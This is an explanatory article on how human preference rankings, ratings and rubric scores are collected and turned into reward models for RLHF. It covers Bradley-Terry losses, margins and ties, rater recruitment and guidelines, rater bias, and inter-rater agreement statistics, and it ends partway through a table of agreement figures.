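# Human preference ranking and rubric scoring of language model outputs for RLHF: methods, reliability and rater bias

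## How human judgments become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, but not to answer questions well. For most requests, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can read two answers and say which they prefer. RLHF collects many such judgments, fits a numerical score to them, called the reward, and adjusts the model until its answers score higher. The people who judge the answers are raters, also called annotators or labelers.

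Much later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. First, contractors write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on them. Next, raters compare several outputs for the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers further prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, so the policy was trained on the reward model's scores, which reflect what the reward model learned from the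 raters, including any mistakes.

### Four ways to judge the same responses

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, and the developer samples four responses. Response A gives the correct cause in plain words. Response B gives the same cause in the vocabulary of a physics course. Response C says only that it has something to do with the air. Response D gives a charming but false explanation, that the sky reflects the sea.

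In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two model outputs and picks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has "about the same" in the middle with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint, so the rater must choose one output.

In a ranking, the rater puts all four responses in order, and the developer splits the order into pairs. Ranking A over B over C over D yields six pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D) from one reading of the four texts. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time to work faster, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over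 the data, so the developers kept all pairs from a prompt together as one training item.

An absolute rating gives each response its own score on a fixed scale. A rubric splits the judgment into written criteria, each with its own score and often a weight. Here the rubric might give three points for the correct cause, two for words a ten-year-old knows and one for staying under 100 words.

| Response | Place in the ranking | Rating, 1 to 5 | Rubric score, out of 6 |
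|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and plain | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B: correct but technical | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C: vague | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D: clear but false | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The formats give different results even though the imaginary rater's opinions have not changed. The five-point scale is too coarse to separate A from B. This happens with real raters too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people both rate and compare the same responses. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the comparisons still showed a consistent preference. The rubric separates A from B but ties C with D, because its author rewarded a correct cause and forgot to penalise a false one.

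For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters score each output from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it invents facts or gives harmful advice), and then rank the whole set. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on pairs of responses labeled only as chosen and rejected, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

### From comparisons to scores

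To learn scores from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives every response a score *r* and lets the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

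When two responses have equal scores, raters prefer each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, raters prefer the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time, with a gap of 1 about 73%, and with a gap of 2 about 88%. If the four explanations of the sky had scores of 1.5, 1, 0 and −1, raters would choose A over B in about 62% of judgments, B over C in about 73% and B over D in about 88%.

Nobody observes these scores. The reward model has to find them. It is usually a language model whose final layer puts out a single number in place of the next word, and training adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

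$$L=-\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training on the pair changes the model little. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient on the score difference is about seven times as large. For a ranking, OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from the prompt.

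The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four would change nothing. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A single score therefore means little by itself. One of the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test set. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats this as a practical defect, since a developer cannot set a threshold for an acceptable answer on such a scale. To anchor the scale, it adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the comparisons.

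The model also assumes that a single score for each response can describe everyone's choices. It cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes. A 62% preference rate also produces the same fitted gap of 0.5 whether every rater finds A and B nearly equal and wavers, or 62% of raters firmly want plain words and 38% firmly want the physics.

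### Ratings, stated strengths and ties

Absolute ratings need no such model of choice. The reward model reads one response, predicts its rating *s*, and pays the square of the error:

$$L=(r(x,y)-s)^2$$

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the response. A prediction of 3 for a response rated 4 costs 1, and a prediction of 2 costs 4. The scores stay on the raters' scale, so a 4 still means what the instructions said it meant.

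Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on ratings and on pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5% in its plain form and 92.7% when it accounted for how strongly raters preferred the winner. The researchers concluded that the format of the judgments matters less than using all the information in them. These results come from one base model in 2024, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* excludes RewardBench from one of its summary scores because of known contamination, so differences of about a point deserve little weight.

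Stated strength can enter the Bradley-Terry loss in two places. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that year, put a margin *m* inside the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues put it outside, as a weight:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m),\qquad L_{\text{weight}}=-m\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a rater calls A much better than D, so that *m* is 3, and the reward model currently scores A 1 point above D. The plain loss is 0.31. The weight triples it to 0.94, exactly as if the pair occurred three times in the data. The margin raises it to 2.13, because subtracting 3 turns the lead of 1 into a deficit of 2. Once A leads by 4, the weighted loss has almost no gradient, while the margin loss still has about the same gradient as the plain loss had at a lead of 1. As a result, margins drove the reward model's scores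 towards two extremes in Meta's experiments, and Meta's report warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

The gains were small. With Meta's larger margins (3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four preference strengths on its scale), the helpfulness reward model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where raters had called one response "significantly better". It fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs where they had called one "negligibly better" or could not decide. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the margin gave no improvement over the plain loss when training began from the base model, and the weight gave an improvement of 1.2 points.

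The Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner, so it handles ties badly. OpenAI encouraged the InstructGPT raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties before training. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences. They then averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarded the 22% of samples where the rounded average was zero. Both methods lose information. If 100 judgments of A against B split into 30 for A, 20 for B and 50 ties, dropping the ties gives a best-fitting reward gap of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 30/20. A 60 to 40 split with no ties would give the same gap.

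Statisticians long ago extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, a rater declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two responses falls below a threshold α. The chance that A wins becomes σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> − α), the same expression as Meta's margin, and the chance of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting both responses' chances of winning. With α at about 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Chen, Yang and colleagues adapted this version to language models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). They found that performance fell when an ordinary training loss treated tied pairs as if they had winners, but not when the loss included a tie term. They tested this on machine translation and summarization, and used automatic scores to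 identify ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but lists the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation.

Pairs of responses with similar quality also become more common as training improves the models. Meta collected 14 batches of comparisons, each with its latest models, and the share of pairs that raters called negligibly different grew sharply over time.

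### From scores to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer no longer needs raters in the loop. The policy receives a new prompt and writes a response that no person has judged. The reward model returns a number, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would soon carry the policy to odd texts on which the reward model's scores mean nothing. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

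$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers can also repeat the process, as Meta did, by collecting new comparisons on the updated policy's outputs so that the reward model is trained on the kind of output it has to score.

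The exact solution to this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by *e* to the power *r*/β and rescales the results to sum to one. For A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.5, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by *e*<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, although raters preferred A only 62% of the time. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move towards it, so a mild preference among raters, or a mild error, can become a near-certainty in the model. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several samples, but the outcome of the penalised objective also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

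Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express a response's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss can train the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses, without sampling or reinforcement learning. Stated preference strength can also be added to this loss, with equally modest results so far. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small model trained with a fixed margin won 50.5% and 50.6% of comparisons against plain DPO on two sets of prompts. The paper's own best method, which normalises margins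 by uncertainty, won 62.6% and 61.5%.

### Reliability, validity, noise and bias

Both routes take the raters' choices as data, so the quality of those choices limits the quality of the result. Four terms describe that quality. Reliability is the extent to which the same raters, or others like them, would give the same judgments again. Validity is the extent to which the judgments capture what they are supposed to capture. Noise is error with no consistent direction. Rater bias is a consistent preference for some feature that raters were not meant to reward.

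Suppose the instructions ask which of two answers is more accurate. The first is short and right, and the second is long, well formatted and wrong. One team of raters works in a hurry and makes random mistakes, so each member has only a 60% chance of picking the right answer. Their individual judgments have low reliability, but if their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time and a vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. A second team works slowly but mistakes length for care, and 95% of its members pick the wrong answer. Their judgments are highly reliable but have very low validity on this question, and adding a thousand raters of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

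A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns both faults. The first team's judgments of pairs like this one would train it to score the right answer about 0.4 higher than the wrong one, which is the correct direction but too small a gap. The second team's judgments would train it to score the wrong answer 2.9 higher.

If the instructions ask only which answer the rater likes better, a 60–40 split might contain no errors, because some people want brevity and others want detail. These differences in preference look just like noise in a table of votes, but averaging them gives the majority's taste rather than a hidden right answer.

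Real datasets rarely let anyone separate these cases cleanly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raw judgments had an agreement coefficient of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The coefficient rose to 0.878 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, removed pairs with widely spread judgments and dropped near-ties. The cleaned data are more consistent but not necessarily more valid, because a filter against outliers removes the one rater who spotted an error as readily as one who was not reading. The same raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses, or that raters may favor what they read last. Randomizing the order for each rater could distinguish between these explanations, whereas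 adding raters who see the same order could not. Randomization would also turn any preference for the last response from a bias into noise.

### Where human judgments stood in 2026

By 2026 human comparisons were one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater, and it may also score responses against a written rubric. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on automatically checkable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a usable one. According to Lambert, most of post-training has some notion of a correct answer, and developers use preferences where there is none, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

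NVIDIA's unusually detailed reports on its open Nemotron models show that human judgments still shape the policy indirectly, through reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the Bradley-Terry scorer with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it judges. The developers trained it to reproduce the helpfulness scores and preference rankings in HelpSteer3, a successor to the dataset above, along with votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and some synthetic safety data. They cite several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data and had a generative reward model compare every pair of responses that the policy produced for a prompt. For the latest generation, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model for chat quality trained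 primarily by RLHF, with newly collected preference data. The reward model compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model, and the reward is the mean of its scores on separate rubrics.

Preferences can also shape the rubric. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learns to write weighted criteria for a conversation, and gets a higher reward when a judge model using those criteria favours the response marked as better in the preference data. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judgments come from other models. Several frontier models score each criterion, and the judge is trained on the median score.

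It is hard to say how common each arrangement is across the industry, because NVIDIA is only one developer and the companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish much less about their data. Lambert lists the right balance of human and AI feedback among the field's open questions. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, because commercial RLHF is closed.

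## What developers have published about collecting judgments

Several developers have described how they recruited, instructed and checked their raters, mostly in appendices to research papers. OpenAI's accounts from 2019 to 2022 and Anthropic's from 2022 are now historical because they concern outdated models, but later programmes borrowed from them. Among recent accounts, NVIDIA's 2025 description of its HelpSteer3 data is unusually detailed.

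### Who the raters were

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues relied on Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to check the raters. They later found that the labels were quite informative but not as good as their own. OpenAI hired and trained raters directly for a later project on summarizing Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It found them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removes one reason to rush. Of the 21 raters who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

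*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the four-part test OpenAI used to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about this ability because it wanted a team that could recognise such speech for many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. The cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags, 75% agreement on the rankings and a writing score of 6, and OpenAI treated them as soft.

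Screening people by their agreement with researchers selects those who already judge as the researchers do. OpenAI's screening may have made little difference, since an unscreened group from the same vendors agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did. In an anonymous, voluntary survey, 17 of 19 respondents agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly, but fewer than half of the team answered, and the questions came from the people who employed them.

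*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its raters by how they wrote. The researchers invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They then reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not select on the judgments themselves, and when they later compared the workers' choices with their own, agreement was poor by the standard of OpenAI's projects. Because so few people made most of the choices, any one worker's preferences could noticeably affect the reward model.

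Anthropic also hired through Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, which made it easier to reward careful work. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. When they told Anthropic that some models' slower replies reduced their hourly earnings, Anthropic raised the pay for those tasks.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions to produce 40,476 comparisons. Each comparison received three to five judgments, so raters made about 19 to 32 each on average. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and programming tasks, and the company Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Raters of science tasks needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of multilingual tasks needed fluency. More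 than half of the general raters were in the United States. Of the code raters, a quarter were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although these companies had the strongest models to label it with.

Wang and colleagues report the two vendors' pay policies but give no amounts, so readers cannot tell what a physics graduate earned for an hour of comparing answers, or whether the pay covered the time needed to check them. Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and local cost of living and lists them on its platform. Translated pays its active raters at least their local minimum wage, limits new sign-ups so that raters spend less unpaid time looking for work, and lets them appeal against bad reviews. Both vendors offer channels for complaints.

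### From a choice to a training example

The programmes also differed in what they asked raters to do with each pair. In OpenAI's summary project, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant before reading the original post. These "naive interpretations" revealed ambiguities that could mislead someone who didn't know the story, even if the summary seemed clear to someone who did. Raters then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

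InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to infer what the writer wanted. They skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Anthropic's raters wrote their own messages, so they knew what they had asked for, but they could also stick to topics that interested them. At each turn they saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

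Meta's reports on its Llama models describe graded comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a process similar to Llama 2's. Raters compared responses from two different models and rated the preferred one significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. For some prompts there was also an edited version of the preferred response, which Meta ranked above both originals. The edited version makes three pairs instead of one, and it can give the reward model an example of a better answer than either model wrote.

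NVIDIA asked the most of each rater. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a rater scored both responses on five separate scales and justified each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The rater then chose one of six strengths of preference and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. If one of the three to five raters marked both responses as invalid, NVIDIA removed the comparison. Otherwise it applied the same outlier filter as in 2024, which removed a comparison if the three closest judgments differed by more than two points. In an example from the 2024 dataset, four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, where a negative number favours the first response. The three closest judgments, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so NVIDIA removed the comparison.

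OpenAI usually collected one judgment per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI report that low-confidence judgments helped their reward model less than confident ones but were still worth keeping, and that leaving out raters who agreed less with the others did not help. These findings need not contradict NVIDIA's practice of dropping outliers. NVIDIA could drop an outlier and still have three judgments left, whereas removing the only judgment of an item also removes the comparison.

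### Where the instructions differed

Raters often compare two responses that are each better in a different way, so the order of priorities in the instructions can determine which one they choose.

| Instructions | What came first | When neither response clearly won |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Essence, then clarity, then accuracy | Raters could express indifference |
| InstructGPT, training data, 2022 | Helpfulness | Raters could mark ties, which OpenAI dropped |
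| InstructGPT, final evaluations, 2022 | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with exceptions | Raters could mark ties |
| Anthropic, 2022 | The rater's own sense of what was helpful and honest | Raters had to choose; Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Following the prompt's instructions, then correctness | Raters had to choose; the shorter response won |

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on judgments that followed different priorities from those it used to evaluate the finished policy. While collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". OpenAI did not put harmlessness first in training because it would then have had to decide which requests a model should refuse. It thought the answer depended on the application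 and feared that a model might overgeneralise and refuse innocent requests, so it left the problem for later work.

Even in the evaluations, raters were supposed to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

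In the earlier example of the blue sky, response C is vague and response D is clear but false. Under the evaluation instructions, C should win because D is far more than slightly untrue. Under the guidelines for HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, two careful raters could choose differently. The guidelines rank instruction following above correctness, and D explains something to a child, as the user asked, while C barely tries. But they also class incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones, and raters are supposed to call a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one.

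In OpenAI's summary project, raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. A woman had written that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, because her mother had left when she was 14 and she was afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not written. The other contained nothing false but missed the essence of the post. Four raters chose the first and three the second. The researchers picked this example by hand to show a hard trade-off. The instructions ranked essence first and accuracy third, but also told raters that there were no "hard and fast rules" for such trade-offs and that they would learn by practice.

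The summary raters could check facts against the post in front of them, without looking anything up. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. But it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines told raters to search the internet whenever they were unsure, and to prefer responses that challenged a false premise or expressed uncertainty where no definite answer existed. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA encouraged searching but limited it to free public sources, which could matter for the science tasks because many research articles are behind paywalls.

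OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. This required them to speculate about how someone might use the text, so OpenAI replaced the question with ones about concrete features, such as violent content or denigration of a protected group. Anthropic collected a separate dataset in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose the more harmful of two. These choices don't show what a good reply to a harmful request would look like, and the conversation always continued from the worse reply. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this design had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others ask raters to choose the better reply.

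For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA filtered out unsafe prompts in advance and told raters to flag and skip any that remained, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for copyrighted text. The rule applied regardless of the user's purpose, even if a novelist wanted help with a scene in which a character builds a bomb. The dataset therefore provides almost no data for training a reward model on when to refuse.

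NVIDIA had raters prefer the shorter of two responses only when they found the two equal in every other respect. With this rule, raters don't have to guess, but some of the "slightly better" labels in the 2024 data reflect only a difference in length.

### How developers checked the work

Most published programmes began with some kind of entrance test. For the summaries, OpenAI's researchers compared many pairs themselves, hired a few raters and discussed disagreements with them before writing the instructions. New raters then did paid training on a shared set of examples. For some examples, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. For the first HelpSteer dataset, released in 2023, candidates took a training course and had to pass trial assignments before joining.

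Developers can also check raters by including questions whose answers they already know. This is harder for preferences than for tasks such as finding a cat in a photograph, because preferences have no answer key. In 2019 Scale AI built one from items on which several trusted raters agreed, and sometimes also used labels from OpenAI's researchers. Raters who did badly on these checks were excluded from the data. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they also penalise attentive raters whose tastes differ from those of the trusted group. They also leave out contested items, where careful judgment matters most.

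After the entrance test, OpenAI drew between 10% and 20% of each summary rater's questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could see which raters disagreed and show them where. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons themselves, and they dismissed the raters who performed worst. They also held office hours and video calls to discuss difficult cases. To check whether raters' standards shifted over the months, they included comparisons between the same basic model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Raters chose the human summaries at a roughly constant rate. In the project described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first had a chance to reply.

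An audit can also show that the raters were right. OpenAI's raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries that came with the dataset. This looked like a mistake, so the researchers read a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, the raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. From the raters' explanations, the researchers found that 13 of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

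Some checks let raters decline tasks. NVIDIA's general raters had to flag tasks that required programming, and raters in the 2024 programme could skip tasks they felt unable to judge. Partly for this reason, some comparisons, under 10%, ended up with fewer than three usable judgments.

### Raters who use AI

Raters can now ask a chatbot which response is better. The resulting judgment looks human but reflects the chatbot's preferences, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Asking raters for long written justifications makes using a chatbot more tempting, because it can produce 250 words in seconds.

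According to the HelpSteer3 paper, NVIDIA did not allow raters to use language models at all. The ban is narrower in the guidelines' overview, where copying AI-generated content "is strictly prohibited". A rater who asked a chatbot for its opinion and then wrote the justification in their own words would break the ban in the paper, but perhaps not the one in the overview. Both vendors took "several measures" to prevent the use of language models, but the paper does not specify them. Vendors can inspect a justification for pasted text, but they have no text to inspect when a rater only clicks on the answer a chatbot recommended.

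Other developers openly combine human and AI judgments. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave AI judges their human raters' guidelines, with up to eight worked examples. They removed the sentences about using language models and, for models without a browser, those about searching the web. A dataset built this way can record which judgments came from people, whereas nobody can separate human from AI judgments afterwards if raters consult chatbots in secret.

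### Written instructions and actual judgments

Published guidelines record what a developer asked for, but they are incomplete, and most guidelines in use in 2026 are unpublished. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions throughout the project and published excerpts from the version used for the final evaluations, which had different priorities from the instructions used to collect the training data. NVIDIA's 2024 appendix includes four of a larger set of worked examples. One of the four fits the rules poorly. The guidelines reserve "better" for a response that is clearly better, but the sample justification for that label is only that "one could consider" the response better because it adds some information.

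Raters do not always follow the instructions they read. Anthropic's workers chose the responses with dead links even though they had been told to reward honesty. In the 2024 NVIDIA programme, which had no option for a tie, some raters picked a winner and then wrote that the two responses were equally good.

To check whether their raters had followed the guidelines, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the raters' written justifications by topic. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the user's writing style. The researchers concluded that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the raters wrote their justifications after learning which reasons were supposed to count. A rater who preferred a response for its warm tone could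 sincerely write that it was clearer. To test whether tone had an effect, a researcher would have to vary it and see whether the raters' choices changed.

In HelpSteer3, preference ratings on general, science and programming tasks clustered around "better" in one direction or the other, while ratings on multilingual tasks clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to state stronger preferences than Translated's raters did on the multilingual tasks, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses more alike. The first explanation is complicated by the 2024 data, which also clustered around a tie even though Scale AI supplied those raters too. Its training may have changed in between, or the newer dataset's harder prompts may have produced clearer winners. The difference matters for training because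 a loss that weights pairs by stated strength would give more influence to raters whose vendor encouraged stronger preferences.

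## How often raters agree with each other

Researchers measure the reliability of judgments, though not their validity, by having several people judge the same responses and counting how often they agree. The result depends heavily on the statistic used, how much the responses differed in quality, and which judgments the researchers had already removed.

### Four statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two people tossing coins would also agree on half of all two-way choices, so Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

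$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if two raters answered at random, each in their usual proportions. When both raters pick each side half of the time, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If both picked the second response 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of pairs by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), and the same 63% would give a kappa of only 0.12.

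Plain kappa counts every disagreement the same. That suits a choice between two responses, but not a scale of preference strengths, on which "better" is close to "much better". Weighted kappa takes the distance between answers into account, and its quadratic version squares that distance:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{\text{mean squared distance between the raters' answers}}{\text{mean squared distance expected by chance}}$$

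Suppose two raters use all six steps of a preference scale equally often, from "first response much better" (1) to "second response much better" (6). When either rater answers 1, the other answers 2, and vice versa. The same holds for 3 and 4, and for 5 and 6. They never give the same answer, so their unweighted kappa is −0.2. Kappa weighted by squared distance is 0.83, because the squared distance between their answers is always 1, compared with an average of 5.8 expected by chance. But the winner changes between steps 3 and 4, so they choose opposite winners on a third of the pairs. If a reward model is trained only on winners, the relevant agreement is therefore 67%, with a kappa of 0.33.

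Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For 63% agreement on a balanced two-way choice, it is 1 − 0.37/0.5, or 0.26. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing judgments, so it suits projects in which hundreds of people each judge a few pairs. Researchers can count all differences equally, as the nominal version does, or use versions that account for the order of the answers or the numerical distance between them, so alpha can be used for both comparisons and ratings.

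The intraclass correlation (ICC) is made for ratings on a numerical scale. It divides the variation in the ratings into three parts and reports the share that comes from the responses themselves:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Raters' scores differ partly because some people are more generous than others, and partly because of individual tastes and slips. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is an imperfect guide to whether raters agree on comparisons. A rater who gives every response ten extra points lowers the ICC but still picks the same winners. The ICC can also be high because some prompts get good answers and others get bad ones, even if raters cannot tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

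### What studies have reported

The best-known agreement rates are older figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points, so the difference does not show that raters matched the researchers' views better than other researchers did. For the conversations in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usually cited figure is 63%. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) cite it alongside OpenAI's in *Same Words, Different Judgments*.

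Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind two more recent datasets and report weighted kappas for both in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four direct comparisons. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Its raters scored each response separately, and the researchers took the difference between the two scores as the preference.

| Data | What people did | Statistic | Value |
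|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Raters and researchers chose between two summaries from one model; indifferent answers excluded | Percent agreement, rater with researcher | 77% |
| The same summaries | The same task | Percent agreement, researcher with researcher | 73% |
| OpenAI's training data, 2020 | Raters chose between summaries from many sources | Percent agreement, rater with rater | 72% |
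| Anthropic's conversations, 2022 | Workers and researchers chose between two replies | Percent agreement | 63% |
| MultiPref | Four raters per pair; slight or significant preference, or a tie | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
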